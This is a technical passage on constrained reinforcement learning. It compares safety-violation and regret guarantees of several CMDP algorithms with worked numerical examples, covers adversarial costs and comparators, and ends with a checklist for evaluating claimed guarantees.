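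The last value comes from an early phase that can last 25 million episodes, each exceeding the limit by up to 2.5. Liu and colleagues' printed formula uses 5 per episode and adds a smaller term, which gives 1.5 × 10⁸. OptPess-PrimalDual's violation is called "bounded" because its bound does not grow with K, but OptCMDP's bound, which does grow, remains smaller until roughly 3 billion episodes. OptCMDP's bound also applies to strong violation, the stricter measure.

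This crossover point depends heavily on how the OptCMDP bound is read and whether logarithmic factors are included. In their comparison table, Liu and colleagues give the bound with S³ where other papers have S², because they read one of its quantities as a count over all states and actions. That makes the bound 5,000√K and lowers the crossover to about 160 million episodes. Including the logarithmic factors instead raises it to around 90 billion, because with δ = 0.05 they multiply the OptPess-PrimalDual constant by about 32 and the OptCMDP bound by only about 6.

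Constants can matter even more. With its printed constants, DOPE+ would never leave its baseline in a run of 250,000 episodes.

An algorithm with a large bound can still perform well, because the bound has to cover the worst problem of a given size. Simulation results are usually much better than the bound, but simulations often use smaller constants than the theorem requires, as with FlexDOME's rescaled margin. The theorem and the experiments then describe different versions of the algorithm.

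### A baseline whose stated cost is wrong

Yu and colleagues assume that the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its exact expected cost. Suppose that in the three-action example the designer believes A costs 0.3, but it really costs 0.45. A is still safe by itself. In the first episode, however, S-OPS plays A with probability 0.714 and B otherwise, and the true expected cost is

0.714 × 0.45 + 0.286 × 0.9 = 0.579,

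which is over the limit of 0.5. In general, if the baseline costs e more than stated and the learner plays it with probability λ, the expected cost can exceed the limit by up to λe.

OptPess-LP fails in a different way. It plays only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between the stated cost and the limit. Suppose the stated cost is 1.5 and the limit is 2.5, so the midpoint is 2. If the true cost is 2.2, the pessimistic estimate stays above 2 as long as the intervals hold, and the learner plays the baseline forever. The same happens if the true cost is 2.7, but then every episode is unsafe. The learner looks cautious in both cases, and a user can tell them apart only by checking the recorded costs.

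Measuring the baseline beforehand takes comparatively few plays. If A's true mean cost were 0.3, the chance of observing an average of 0.45 or more over 70 plays would be below 5%. A designer who is unsure should overstate the cost, which narrows the assumed margin and slows learning but doesn't make the learner unsafe.

### A margin near zero

The number of episodes before the main DOPE+ term becomes informative grows as 1/d². It is 250,000 for d = 1, 25 million for d = 0.1 and 2.5 billion for d = 0.01.

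Many papers treat the margin as a constant and leave it out of the stated rate. Stradi, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in CMDPs*, criticize this practice and state how large the margin has to be for their own algorithm, PDGD-OPS. It caps the multiplier at K^(1/4), and the √K rate requires

20mH²/ρ² ≤ K^(1/4),

where m is the number of limits. For one limit, five steps and ρ = 1, the left side is 500, so K must be at least 62.5 billion. In shorter runs, the guarantee for costs with a fixed distribution weakens to K^(3/4). When the condition holds, the multiplier stays below the cap with high probability. A multiplier stuck at its cap is therefore a warning that the margin is too small for the better rate.

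If nobody can establish a margin, a designer who can tolerate unsafe episodes should use an algorithm whose bound doesn't contain one, such as OptCMDP or the newer WC-OPS. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for costs with a fixed distribution, the regret and strong violation of WC-OPS both grow as √K, even if no policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

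### A model that does not fit

In the linear vehicle example, the learner predicts the cost of a medium speed by averaging the costs of the slow and fast speeds. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner predicts 0.3, but vibration raises the actual cost at medium speed to 0.6. The learner's interval is narrower at medium speed than at either end, even though its error is largest there, and more drives at the two ends only narrow the interval further.

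A tabular learner has the same problem if its states leave out something important, such as whether the road is wet. So does a learner whose cost sensor always reads 0.1 too low, because more data does not correct the error. Guessing the norm bound creates this risk in safe Bayesian optimization.

When a model is poor, average costs typically fall outside their intervals more often than δ allows. The algorithms don't check for this, so the designer has to. This check won't reveal a faulty sensor, because the learner compares the sensor's readings only with each other.

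### The failure probability

The δ in an algorithm's formulas may not be the probability that the guarantee fails. Yu and colleagues prove that the DOPE+ correction for transition errors works with probability at least 1 − 14δ, while the intervals Stradi and colleagues use for S-OPS hold with probability at least 1 − 5δ. If a designer sets δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probabilities are only 30% and 75%. For 95% confidence in the DOPE+ correction, δ must be about 0.0036, which widens the basic confidence intervals by only 6% in a run of 250,000 episodes.

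The probability also applies only to a single run. If 100 vehicles learn separately and each has an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 99.4%. Dividing δ by another 100 reduces that chance to at most 5% and makes the intervals about 16% wider than with δ = 0.05.

The theorem doesn't bound the excess in a failed run. With 250,000 episodes and a cost limit of 2.5, "zero violation with 95% probability" is compatible with an expected strong violation of 0.05 × 2.5 × 250,000 = 31,250. The theorem can't rule out such a failure, though this doesn't mean that one is likely.

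### When costs change

Most of these guarantees assume that costs follow a fixed distribution. Suppose A costs 0.3 for 10,000 episodes and 0.7 from then on, and the learner keeps playing it. The average of all its observations stays at or below 0.5 for another 10,000 episodes, by which time the strong violation is 2,000.

Forgetting old data helps with a single change, but no method can handle every sequence of costs. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* with a game in which an opponent decides whether each round is calm or rough. The learner chooses at the same time and must keep its average cost at or below zero.

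| Learner's action | Calm round | Rough round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Careful | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The benchmark, or comparator, is the best fixed mixture of the two actions that meets the limit on average over the whole run. If at most half the rounds are rough, this mixture always uses the bold action and earns 1 per round. If every round is rough, it uses the bold action half the time and earns nothing.

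Suppose the first 1,000 rounds are rough. If the rest are rough too, the learner should have been bold in only half of them, but if 1,000 calm rounds follow, it should have been bold throughout. The learner has to choose before it observes the later rounds.

The opponent exploits this in repeated cycles:

1. It plays rough rounds until the learner has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far.
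2. It then plays an equal number of calm rounds and starts again.

If the first step never ends, almost all rounds are rough, and the learner is bold more than three quarters of the time. Its average cost stays at about 0.5 or more, so its violation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Otherwise, at the end of each cycle, half of all rounds so far have been rough, and the comparator has earned 1 per round. By the time the calm phase began, at least halfway through the run so far, the learner had been careful in at least a quarter of the rounds. It has therefore been careful in at least an eighth of all rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round.

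Either regret or violation must grow in proportion to K, even if the learner knows the whole table and safe rounds can offset unsafe ones.

### Which comparator makes learning possible

Positive results for adversarial costs use a weaker comparator or limit how much the costs change. For a run that is half calm and half rough, the comparators earn very different amounts:

| Comparator | Reward per round | Can regret and violation both grow more slowly than K? |
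|---|---|---|
| Best fixed mixture that is safe on average | 1 | No |
| Highest target that Mannor and colleagues prove attainable | 0.5 | Yes |
| Best mixture for each round, safe in that round | 0.5 | In general, only if changes are limited |
| Best fixed mixture that is safe in every round | 0.25 | Yes |

The comparator in the last row takes the bold action half the time, the most allowed in a rough round. It earns 0.5 in calm rounds and 0 in rough ones.

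Safety in every round helps because of a term that appears in primal-dual proofs,

Σ λₖ × (the comparator's excess cost in round k),

where λₖ is the learner's multiplier. If the comparator is safe in every round, no part of this sum is positive, however the multiplier moves. If it is safe only on average, the opponent can make its excess +1 whenever the multiplier is 2 and −1 whenever the multiplier is 0. The excesses then cancel, but the weighted sum grows by 1 per round on average.

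When costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the learner sets λₖ before each draw, so the comparator needs to be safe only in expectation. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) stress this difference in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. They study a learner that picks a point from a convex set and then sees the complete loss and cost functions. For random costs, their algorithm has regret of order √K and weak violation of order √K ln K, without requiring a margin.

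Treating random costs as a special case of adversarial ones can weaken a regret guarantee. If a fair coin decides whether each round is calm or rough, always being bold is safe in expectation and earns 1, but a comparator that must be safe in every round earns only 0.25. A learner could have no regret against that comparator and miss three quarters of the available reward.

For CMDPs, Zhu and colleagues use the comparator that is safe in every episode, and their learner sees all the costs after each episode. Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, obtain √K bounds on regret and strong violation when the learner sees only the losses and costs of its own actions. They allow adversarial losses and costs and unknown transitions, and need neither a margin nor a safe policy. Because of the impossibility result, their comparator can't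 be the best policy that is safe on average. They build on a method by Sinha and Vaze whose comparator is safe in every round.

Such a comparator can be very weak. If a storm in one episode out of a million makes stopping the only safe action in some situation, the comparator has to stop in that situation in all million episodes. If some episode has no safe policy at all, the comparator doesn't exist.

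### Settling for a fraction of the reward

A different compromise keeps the strong comparator but aims for only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of its reward. In a one-step problem with costs between −1 and 1 and a limit of zero, suppose some cautious policy is at least ρ below the limit in every round. Play any other policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the cautious one otherwise. The expected cost in each round is at most

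ρ/(1 + ρ) × 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) × ρ = 0.

The mixture is therefore safe in every round, and if rewards are never negative, it earns at least that fraction of the other policy's reward.

PDGD-OPS achieves this fraction of the best reward attainable by a policy that is safe on average. The argument above doesn't require the other policy to be safe, and WC-OPS achieves the same fraction of the best reward attainable without any limit. WC-OPS uses a margin that must hold at every state and action the cautious policy visits. For ρ = 0.1, the fraction is only 9%. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still lists this type of guarantee as the state of the art for bandits with adversarial costs.

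Both algorithms also handle costs with a fixed distribution, and the designer doesn't have to specify which case applies. WC-OPS starts with ordinary averages. If its total violation passes a threshold, it gives recent observations more weight, since a violation that large suggests the costs are changing. But with the printed constants and the problem sizes used above, the threshold is higher than any possible violation for about the first 2 billion episodes. Until then, WC-OPS keeps using ordinary averages even if the costs change. The PDGD-OPS guarantee for adversarial costs requires the same condition on the margin as its √K rate, which means at least 62.5 billion episodes in the earlier example.

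### Bounds that depend on the amount of change

Real environments seldom change adversarially. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2023) add up how much the rewards, costs, transitions and optimal policies change from one episode to the next. The learner periodically discards its data and restarts, and its regret is measured against the best safe policy for each episode. The designer must know the total change, B, in advance. If the designer also knows a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every episode, the tabular bounds on regret and weak violation both grow as K^(2/3) B^(1/3). Without a known margin, the designer must instead know how much the costs and transitions change within each block between restarts, and the bounds are weaker. Depending on a setting that trades regret against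 violation, they range from K^(2/3) for regret and K^(5/6) for violation to K^(3/4) for both, again multiplied by B^(1/3).

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, instead measure corruption, C, the total distance between the mean rewards or costs in each episode and the fixed values that best fit the whole run. Their algorithm's regret and strong violation are of order √K + C, measured against the best fixed policy that is safe on average. If C is known, the learner widens its intervals to allow for it. If C is unknown, the learner runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for C and learns which copy to follow.

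The two measures suit different kinds of change. The table applies them to changes in a single cost over a million episodes. It assumes a known margin and leaves out the other factors in the bounds and any changes in the optimal policy.

| Change in cost | B | C | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | √K + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent jump of 0.4, halfway through | 0.4 | 200,000 | 7,400 | 201,000 |
| 1,000 separate one-episode glitches of 0.4 | 800 | 400 | 93,000 | 1,400 |

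A machine that wears out or a new traffic law is closer to the first row, and a sensor that occasionally fails is closer to the second. But the other factors in Ding and Lavaei's bound are large. With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a margin of 1 and B = 10, the bound is about 1,500K^(2/3), which is uninformative for the first 28 million episodes.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. Find the formula for violation. If the maximum with zero is outside the sum, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.
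2. Identify the comparator, and check whether it must be safe on average, in expectation or in every episode.
3. Put in the real values of K, H, S, A and the margin, including the terms that don't grow with K. Compare the result with the worst that could happen without any guarantee.
4. List everything the designer must supply, and work out what happens if each value is wrong by 20%.
5. Convert δ into the probability that the guarantee fails anywhere in the fleet.
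6. Check whether costs may change, and whether the learner sees all of them or only those of its own actions.
7. Check whether the guarantee covers every policy played, the average policy or the final one.
8. Compare the constants in the experiments with those in the theorem.
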